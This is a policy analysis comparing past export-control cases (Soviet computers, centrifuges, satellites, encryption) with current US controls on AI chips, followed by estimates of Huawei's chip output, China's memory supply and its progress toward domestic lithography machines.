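The main dispute is about countries with weaker industries. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on foreign purchases. Montgomery goes further in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation overall. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole plans for a difficult European design and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing the work and can't easily write down. Pakistan took about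 six years to develop its version. Buying parts abroad also exposed Khan's customers to Western intelligence agencies, which infiltrated Khan's network and eventually shut it down.

Kemp agrees that Khan's help was often counterproductive but draws the opposite lesson. Most of these countries had started their own programs before they received foreign help, and Kemp thinks they would probably have succeeded if they had stuck with a simpler machine. If governments close the black market, future programs may stick with simpler machines and be harder to detect. Montgomery replies, in effect, that countries look for shortcuts because they doubt their own abilities. Even Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that running a research program is still hard, and that technology barriers can make a badly run program worse.

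Kemp's argument is the more convincing one for a rival with strong manufacturing. Nobody disputes that industrial countries could build centrifuges. China started its program in 1961, and decades later American intelligence was still unsure whether China had a centrifuge plant. The controls may have slowed Libya, but they had little chance of stopping a state like China.

Dependence on American enriched uranium also encouraged some countries to build their own centrifuges. Their interest grew in 1973, when Washington briefly stopped taking new orders because it feared a shortage. Huang warns of this effect, although Washington's reason in this case was limited capacity. Most of the countries that learned to enrich uranium never built a bomb, which Kemp attributes to security ties, economic interests and norms against nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp wanted governments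 to reconsider how much effort they put into controlling supply.

### Commercial satellites

The United States restricted satellite exports to protect rocket technology. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped the Chinese launch company work out why this rocket and an earlier one had failed, and officials worried that the advice would also improve China's ballistic missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the strict rules for weapons, from 1999.

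Few other countries treated commercial satellites as arms, and European manufacturers could build them. In 2002, about three years after the American rules changed, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, which supposedly had no American parts that required a license. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005, about six years after the change. The Space Review found that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the American rules since the change, and that Chinese buyers had turned to European models.

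American satellite manufacturers soon complained of heavy losses. A trade group quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) said the American share of the world market had fallen from 75 to 45 percent in less than two years. The Space Review reported a fall from 83 to 50 percent over a longer period, and a study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory reported one from 63 to 41 percent. The figures differ because the sources measured different things over different years, but all show a large drop.

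The timing of the drop makes it hard to blame mainly on the controls. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, points out that the industry's revenue statistics count a satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the customer ordered it. Much of the early decline in those figures therefore involves satellites ordered before the rules changed. The telecommunications bust also bankrupted several American space companies in the early 2000s. World revenue from satellite manufacturing had already fallen from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite (2000). The same article accepted that nobody could say exactly how much of the lost share was due to controls.

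The American share also recovered while the rules were still in force. It was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, higher than before the controls. By Hoffner's figures, most of the lost share had already returned when William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, called it "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

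The foreign substitute was also less independent than its makers advertised. A State Department investigation found that the most successful ITAR-free satellite contained American parts for which several suppliers had failed to get export licenses. The manufacturer had dropped the line by 2013, a year before the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the looser Commerce Department rules.

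Even so, the controls cost American companies sales. Companies told the Air Force study that licensing problems had lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, equal to about 1 percent of American space revenue. In a later government survey, 223 companies said that the rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free products. Companies that want looser rules have an interest in reporting large losses, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* also describes European companies gradually designing American parts out of satellites and rocket motors. Component suppliers can keep losing sales even after satellite makers have recovered theirs.

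Hardly any of this research measures how the controls affected China, the country they were meant to slow. China launched the first test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000 and went on to build a large space industry, but it had military and economic reasons to do so even without the controls. Hoffner lists their effect on China's progress as a question for further research. The satellite case is therefore much better evidence of what a country loses by acting alone than of whether controls slow a rival.

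### Encryption software

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could usually export it only in a weakened form, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher using idle computers broke a message protected by one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every value, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home were 2⁸⁸ times harder to break this way.

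The intended targets of US export controls on encryption did not need a factory to obtain it. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon circulated abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters exported PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

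Foreigners could also write their own encryption software. Early versions of PGP used a cipher designed in Switzerland. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. In 2000 the American government chose a Belgian design as the new encryption standard for its own use.

The controls left many foreign users with weak encryption for several years, because most people use whatever comes with their browser. That may have helped American intelligence agencies read ordinary traffic, but a foreign government or a careful criminal could download stronger encryption. American companies had to maintain separate domestic and export versions, and risked losing foreign customers to competitors who sold strong encryption. The Clinton administration removed most of the limits in January 2000.

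The weak export keys remained a security risk for much longer, including for American users, because many websites and browsers kept supporting them for compatibility. In 2015, security researchers showed that attackers could trick a modern browser into using one of these keys, then break the key within hours on rented computers.

### What made the difference

The table compares the four cases on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

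| | Difficulty of copying | Capable suppliers outside the controls | Pace of improvement | Allied support | Time to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet computers** | Very high | Few | Fast | Broad but disputed | About 7 years for the first IBM copies; still 5 to 10 years behind in 1988 |
| **Centrifuges** | Low for an industrial state | Several | Slow; the basic design remained good enough | Broad, but too late | About 2 years on average |
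| **Satellites** | High | European manufacturers | Moderate | Little | 3 years to market, 6 to launch |
| **Encryption** | Almost none | Hundreds of products | Slow; older ciphers remained good enough | Partial | Almost immediate |

Satellites and mainframe computers were both complicated products, but China could buy a satellite from Europe, while the Soviet Union had no comparable supplier of advanced computers outside CoCom. Export controls on a product that is hard to make can therefore still fail if another country sells it. Allied support is not enough either, since small teams built centrifuges even though Western governments cooperated on controlling them.

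How fast a technology improves determines whether an old copy is still useful. A Soviet copy of a 1965 mainframe was outdated when it arrived, but a centrifuge based on a 1950s design can still enrich uranium for a bomb. In the passage Nextgov quotes, Kemp likewise said that the technology needed for nuclear weapons did not change while countries' own abilities grew.

Four well-known cases can't establish a general rule, especially when several conditions occurred together. Soviet computing combined a difficult, fast-improving product with few outside suppliers and cooperative allies, so the case can't show which of these mattered most, or whether central planning mattered more than any of them. The outcomes aren't strictly comparable either, because the satellite evidence is mostly about American market share, while the evidence on computers and centrifuges is about what the target managed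 to build.

Of these cases, Soviet computing is the closest to advanced AI chips. The chips are extremely hard to make, they improve every year or two, and a handful of companies in allied countries control the critical steps in making them. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, for example, is a tighter bottleneck than anything CoCom had in computing. Soviet engineers also found that a good chip design didn't solve the problem of manufacturing it, and Huawei is finding the same now.

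China is a much stronger competitor than the Soviet Union was. Its technology companies compete fiercely at home, sell abroad and employ engineers who have worked at leading foreign firms. China is also spending heavily to develop its own lithography machines. Controls would therefore probably leave China less far behind than the Soviet Union, which lagged by five to ten years.

The satellite case shows the risk of restricting exports in parts of the chip supply chain where allied or Chinese firms can replace an American supplier. If Washington stops an American company from selling a tool that a Japanese or Dutch company still offers, the American company loses a customer, with little effect on China.

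Whether chips will resemble centrifuges depends on which danger the controls are meant to address. A country with 5,000 centrifuges can make a bomb, whether or not another country has better ones. If dangerous AI capabilities need only a fixed amount of compute, as Huang argued, controls can delay them but not prevent them. If the aim is to stay ahead, China has to match a level that keeps rising, as the Soviet Union had to with computers.

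AI models themselves are closer to encryption. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone can copy the file at almost no cost. A country that downloads such a model still needs chips to run it for millions of users or to train a better one, but it doesn't need the compute used to train the original.

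## Production estimates: how much AI hardware China can make

Whether AI chips turn out like Soviet computers depends first on how many China can make. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, does not publish production figures, so outsiders estimate them from evidence about its suppliers.

### How outsiders estimate output

A fab prints the same circuit many times on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. Machines then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. Huawei's recent AI chips each hold two large dies and several stacks of memory in one package.

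To estimate a year's output, an analyst needs to know how many wafers the fab processes, what share of the dies work, how much memory the chipmaker can get and how powerful each finished chip is. A chip needs both dies and memory, so the scarcer of the two sets the limit:

finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

compute = finished chips × H100e per chip

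Some packages also fail during assembly. Epoch AI assumes that one in five of Huawei's does.

Performance figures are the easiest to find because Huawei publishes specifications, but wafer capacity is much harder to establish. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Huang.) According to index.vn, Morgan Stanley expected all of China to reach only 20,000 a month by 2027, even though it also counted less advanced 12-nanometer chips. The two forecasts for 2027 differ by a factor of four, which is a good reason to distrust any single forecast.

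### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate so far. It starts from memory, which Epoch thinks limits Huawei this year, and matches each type of memory to the chip that can use it. The main chips are the Ascend 910C, which was Huawei's best in 2025, and two versions of the new Ascend 950. The 950PR uses memory that is slower but more plentiful than the HBM in the 950DT.

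| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The last two columns use the chips' published speeds. They add up to about 870,000 H100e, within 2 percent of Epoch's figure of 880,000 for all 1.5 million chips.

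Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100e. Nvidia therefore makes 5.9 ÷ 1.5 = 3.9 times as many chips. Its average chip is worth 23 ÷ 5.9 = 3.9 H100e, while Huawei's is worth 0.88 ÷ 1.5 = 0.59, so the average Nvidia chip is about 6.6 times as powerful. The two gaps multiply:

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Nvidia makes about 26 times as much compute each year as Huawei. Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei.

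Half of the chip count is based on a press report of Huawei's plans, which could slip. RTHK (2026) reported in March, citing two insiders, that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs during the year. The H100e figures probably also overstate the processing power of Huawei's chips. A 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's processing power according to its specifications, but engineers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek measured 60 percent.

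The comparison also covers only one company from each country. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that adding Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would raise the Chinese total by about 12 percent, while adding Google's chips would raise the American total by 34 percent. Counting more companies would therefore probably widen the gap. The gap in installed stock is much smaller, about five to one by the estimate cited earlier, because Chinese firms also own many Nvidia chips.

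### Why large dies are hard to make

Dust and printing errors leave defects scattered over a wafer, and one bad defect can ruin a die. If the defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is

yield = exp(−defect density × area)

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Each of the two dies in the 910C measures about 6.65 square centimeters. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26 percent of these dies would work (exp(−0.2 × 6.65)). The dies in the 950 measure only about 4 square centimeters, so about 45 percent would work at the same defect density.

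The difference is larger still when counted in finished chips. Ignoring waste around the edge, a wafer has room for about 106 of the 910C's larger dies, of which 28 work, enough for 14 chips. It has room for about 177 of the 950's smaller dies, of which 79 work, enough for almost 40 chips. Each 950 is weaker than a 910C in H100e terms, but a wafer still yields about 20 H100e of 950s, compared with 11 H100e of 910Cs.

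This probably explains why Huawei's new chip for 2026 has less processing power than the one before it, which McGuire took as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips at home. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve the yield, since SMIC now has to make them, whereas TSMC made many of the 910C's dies. These explanations are compatible, because a smaller die is a sensible choice given the process Huawei has, but a company with access to a mature process would have less reason to make one.

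Nobody outside SMIC knows its real defect density. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited yields below 50 percent at SMIC and about 90 percent at TSMC. Goldman Sachs expects SMIC's advanced yields to rise from 23 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2030 and 75 percent in 2035, according to *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* (Observatorio Global UDLAP). These yields are hard to compare without knowing the die sizes, but they show how much SMIC could gain from practice alone. Halving the illustrative defect density would raise the yield of the 665-square-millimeter die from 26 to 51 percent, nearly doubling output with no new machines.

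Yield does not limit Huawei's production in 2026, though. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, and after assembly losses, all of this year's 950s would need fewer than 3,000 wafers a month. That is about 6 percent of the capacity that Patel and Kourabi's team estimated for SMIC, and SMIC could supply that many even if Morgan Stanley's lower figures are right.

### Memory, the present bottleneck

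Huawei has relied partly on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues counted 13 million stacks that China had acquired. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between Washington's announcement of the memory controls in December 2024 and the date they took full effect. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

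Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the memory stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 910Cs after assembly losses. Epoch estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000, bringing the total to the 430,000 in the table. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors and calls the result highly speculative. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

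After that, Huawei depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated that CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. HBM is also hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack eight or more thin memory dies and connect them without cracking or warping any. Wang, Xie and Patel estimate yields of 35 percent for the dies and 70 percent for stacking, so only about a quarter of the potential output survives both steps.

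Technical difficulty only partly explains the HBM shortage. Ordinary memory is scarce worldwide and very profitable, and a wafer yields more than three times as much of it as of HBM. CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Beijing could order the company to make more HBM, and Wang and colleagues already assume that it will push for this. Switching would still take time, because CXMT would have to install different tools and improve its yields.

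The switch to Chinese HBM seems to be going slowly. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because Epoch treats CXMT's wafer figures as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, Huawei's total would still be only about 5 percent of Nvidia's.

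Epoch also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggling and the slower memory in the 950PR. The gap in yearly compute is then far wider than 26-fold, and its causes change over time:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Yearly compute (the product) | About 200 times | About 100 times |

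CXMT's expansion closes much of the memory gap by 2028. But by then Nvidia will have moved to chips that do far more calculation per gigabyte of memory, so Huawei's weaker chips become almost as large a handicap as its lack of memory.

Epoch tested a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. This would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers it implausible. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's. That is reassuring for supporters of controls who care about the ratio, but less so for those who care about the absolute amount, since 11 million H100e is almost half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

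Patel and colleagues' forecast gives a rough idea of what the memory controls have achieved. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies that Chinese fabs could supply. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, over four times Epoch's estimate of actual output but still only a sixth of Nvidia's output.

### Earlier estimates and more hopeful ones

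A year ago, estimates of Huawei's production differed by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's median case was 400,000. He called 800,000 "very aggressive" and said it was twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire cited SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but that looks like the firm's forecast for 2026. Epoch's central estimate for 2025 is now 800,000.

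| | Huawei AI chips, 2025 | Huawei AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

McGuire's estimate of the number of chips was therefore much too low, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Even in his aggressive case, Huawei makes only 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In his median case, the share is less than 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027. These shares would still be very small if doubled. However, a critic of controls could fairly say that Washington and its supporters underestimated Chinese production by half or more.

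SemiAnalysis's estimate was almost exactly right for 2025 but far too low for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected output to collapse to 300,000 chips or fewer once the foreign memory ran out. They were about right for chips that use Chinese HBM, since Epoch attributes 240,000 chips to it, but they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei built half of its 2026 chips around slower memory anyway and designed them for work in which memory speed matters less. This is the kind of substitution predicted in the objection, and it happened within about a year. However, the 950PR moves data to and from its memory at half the speed of the 910C.

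Some banks and research firms are much more optimistic about China. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expects domestic chips to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end market this year. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* cites a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share will fall to 8 percent. According to Aigazine, Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to produce $91 billion of AI chips in 2028, slightly more than the $88 billion that Chinese customers will want.

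These forecasts measure market share and demand in dollars, not computing power. Market shares partly reflect the bans themselves, as with the figures Huang cited for Nvidia, and demand in dollars is a poor guide to how much compute the money buys. Epoch assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000. If Chinese chips cost the same in 2028 and matched Huawei's planned 960, at about 1 H100e each, $91 billion would buy about 4.5 million H100e. China could then be self-sufficient by Bernstein's measure with only about 5 percent of the compute that Epoch expects Nvidia to make that year.

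Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, expects worldwide supply and demand for AI chips to balance in about 2029, and perhaps later in China. He said Huawei supplies as many Ascend chips as it can make, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026).

Caixin Global's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects China's shortfall in advanced wafers to narrow from 92 percent of demand in 2025 to 34 percent in 2035. The forecast supply growth of 46 percent a year is between the 40 and 60 percent assumed for a rival's home industry in the earlier table of hypothetical bans. But the withheld imports in that table grew by at most 50 percent a year, whereas Epoch expects Nvidia's yearly compute to double every year, from 23 million H100e in 2026 to almost 100 million in 2028.

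Huawei's output could also double every year in an optimistic scenario from Epoch, in which China's memory makers start 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, Nvidia would still make about seven times as much as Huawei in 2030.

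### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each generation, from the 950 in 2026 to the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. The 970 would be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. When Nvidia's next designs arrive in 2027, its best chip will have about 17 times the rated performance of Huawei's best chip.

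The doubling has to come mostly from adding silicon, because SMIC cannot make the transistors much smaller. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. SMIC's next process should fit about 20 percent more. Epoch expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nanometers or worse for the rest of the decade, because it lacks EUV machines and Chinese-made replacements are unlikely before 2030. Larger packages with more dies can make up some of the difference, but each one uses more of SMIC's wafers, and a failure during assembly wastes more dies.

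Huawei has since moved part of this schedule forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that the 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the training version is now three quarters ahead of the earlier plan, but that Huawei also admitted supply could not keep up with demand. An earlier launch shortens the design lag but adds little compute if the company still lacks the memory to build the chip in large numbers.

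For the 2030s, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. This would fit more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. China's large packaging industry can still import most of the machines that bond the layers together.

Yield is again the difficulty with stacking dies. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. If a 137-square-millimeter phone die has a yield of 70 percent, an 800-square-millimeter AI die with the same defect density has a yield of 12 percent. A stack needs two good dies, so even if the bonding never failed, about half of the stacked phone chips would work (0.7 × 0.7), and fewer than 2 percent of the stacked AI chips would. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

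### Electricity, clusters and sheer quantity

Huang's argument that China can connect more chips and run them on cheap power is partly right. McGuire, who wants strict controls, accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation. According to Blablová and Rahman's figures, a 910C uses about twice as much electricity per calculation as a B200.

To match the 23 million H100e that Nvidia will make this year, China would need 39 million chips of the kind Huawei is making in 2026, and Huawei is making 1.5 million. China would also need more electricity. At the 910C's efficiency, that much computing power would draw about 20 gigawatts, compared with 10 for B200s, before counting cooling and networks. China might well find the extra 10 gigawatts.

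Larger clusters have a similar limit. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 910Cs with very fast links, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. On paper, the Huawei system has about 1.8 times the processing power of 72 B200s, but it needs more than five times as many chips and about three and a half times the electricity. Still, the engineering is impressive, and Epoch considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive.

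Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed path to every other chip, so data traveling between distant chips shares links that may be congested. The system works best when software keeps most traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei has not published network measurements that would show how well this works.

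Running a model for the public is the work that suits many weak chips best, because separate groups of chips can serve separate users. The system first processes the user's whole prompt at once (prefill), which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little data movement. It then writes the answer piece by piece (decode), rereading the model's weights from memory for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at decode.

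The 950DT also compares well on price for work that depends on memory speed. Epoch estimates that it offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, although the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar.

Training a leading model is much harder to spread over weak chips. Tens of thousands of chips have to work on the same task and constantly exchange results, so one slow link or faulty chip can hold up the rest. Software also matters more for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that many Chinese companies used Huawei chips to run models and saved their Nvidia chips for training.

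That division may be fading. Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, argues that new programming tools are closing the software gap, according to Huxiu. Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, reports that Huawei intends its 960 system for both training and running models of up to 10 trillion parameters. Training also relies more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. Most of the computing goes into running the model on those attempts, so chips that are good only at running models can do a growing share of training. But buyers still seem to want American chips. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

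If danger begins at a fixed amount of compute, as Huang's threshold argument implies, Huawei's total output matters, not its output relative to Nvidia's. Excluding the 950PRs, Huawei's production in 2026 comes to about 750,000 chips, or 490,000 H100e. Xu says that China's leading laboratories now need clusters of about 200,000 chips, so this is enough for three such clusters. It is also nearly twice the processing power of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire described in December 2025 as the largest AI data center then operating. Chinese factories can therefore already supply a few projects as large as the leading American ones of a year ago, if Beijing concentrates the chips and the software works. Keeping up is harder, because the compute used to train the leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2018.

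## Chipmaking machines: forecasts of Chinese self-supply and the first results

China's chip factories still mostly use foreign lithography machines. A ban on chips takes effect as soon as shipments stop, but a ban on machines works slowly because fabs can keep using the foreign machines they already own for years. Machines matter more in the long run, because a country that makes its own can build as many fabs as it can pay for and staff, leaving other governments little to withhold except materials and parts.

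China is furthest behind in lithography. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply chain executive whose clients include major Chinese chipmakers called local lithography tools "still a blank spot".

### How DUV machines make 7-nanometer chips

A lithography machine projects a tiny image of the circuit onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. The narrowest lines and gaps it can print in one exposure have a width of about

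k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and is about 0.3 in a good fab. Advanced DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV, according to TrendForce (2025). Immersion DUV machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and lets them print lines about 43 nanometers wide (0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35). An EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 can print lines about 12 nanometers wide.

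Node names no longer match real dimensions, and the tightest patterns on a 7-nanometer chip have lines and gaps roughly 15 to 20 nanometers wide. EUV can print these in one exposure. With DUV, the fab has to build up the pattern in stages, a process called multipatterning. The fab can split the pattern between several masks and expose the layer once for each. Or it can print coarse lines, deposit a thin film on both sides of each one and etch the original away, which leaves two narrower lines, or four if the process is repeated.

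Each stage has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers, and losses compound from step to step. If a process adds 30 steps and each spoils 1 percent of the dies, only 74 percent survive (0.99³⁰). TrendForce cites investor estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer wafers could cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with a yield as low as 33 percent. If TSMC's yield is 90 percent for dies of the same size, each working SMIC chip could cost about four times as much.

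### A forecast based on ASML's history

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, June 2026) estimated when China would have its own machines in large-scale commercial use. It covered immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometer chips and EUV machines that can make 5-nanometer chips. It used ASML as the reference, which has a monopoly on EUV machines and had 98.7 percent of the immersion DUV market in 2024.

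The AI Futures Project forecast uses two methods. One adds the time the whole industry took to the year China started. The first DUV research tool appeared in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometer production 30 years later, in 2018. China's oldest lithography company, SMEE, was founded in 2002, which gives 2032. Counting instead from the first commercial DUV tools, ASML's in 1991 and SMEE's in 2011, gives 2038.

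The other method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model. In 2025 China's best machine was a 28-nanometer prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. The forecast compares this prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to ship a machine capable of 7-nanometer production, and TSMC started producing 7-nanometer chips commercially three years after that.

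| | Industry method | Machine-matching method | Suggested anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immersion DUV for 7 nm** | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 | Mid-2030s |
| **EUV for 5 nm** | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 | Late 2030s |

The two methods agree fairly well, but both assume that China will move at ASML's pace. ASML improved its machines as its customers moved from one node to the next and wasn't aiming for 7 nanometers in 1988, so the 30 years partly reflect how fast the chip market developed. A state that wants 7-nanometer chips now might need less time.

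AI Futures Project gives several other reasons for an earlier date. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, so they can skip others, such as the liquid xenon that ASML tried as a fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin droplets. They can also take apart imported machines, hire ASML's former staff and use trade secrets that hackers steal. The third phase of China's national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its stated targets, so suppliers can develop parts without first finding a commercial customer. AI may also speed up the design and software work, which could matter more than it did in June if Amodei is right about how much AI progress has accelerated. But engineers would still have to test the machines on real wafers.

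The main reason for a later date is that new machines improve through use, and Chinese chipmakers have avoided using Chinese lithography machines. SMEE built a 90-nanometer prototype in 2011 and has sold almost none since. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker "has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fabs. ASML had much stronger partners. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it to sustain more than a decade of unprofitable EUV development, and TSMC's yearly revenue is about 15 times SMIC's.

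China's suppliers are also weaker. ASML could rely on companies such as Zeiss, which already led the world in optics. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the immersion photoresist market at under 1 percent.

Other forecasters expect faster progress. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His forecast may be closer to AI Futures Project's than it appears from the dates, because the pre-commercial stage can last many years. ASML's own EUV machines were arguably in that stage from 2006 to 2019.

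### The first Chinese immersion machines

On July 27, 2026, the news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. Two days later, a source told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company has two state-owned shareholders and has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The source also said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

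ASML's shares dropped about 8 percent on the first report. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, treated the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures forecast, which was "barely a month old". But the forecast was about machines that make 7-nanometer chips in large numbers, and its range began in 2032. It also already accounted for SMIC's tests of Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometer machine and the possibility that mass production would begin in 2027.

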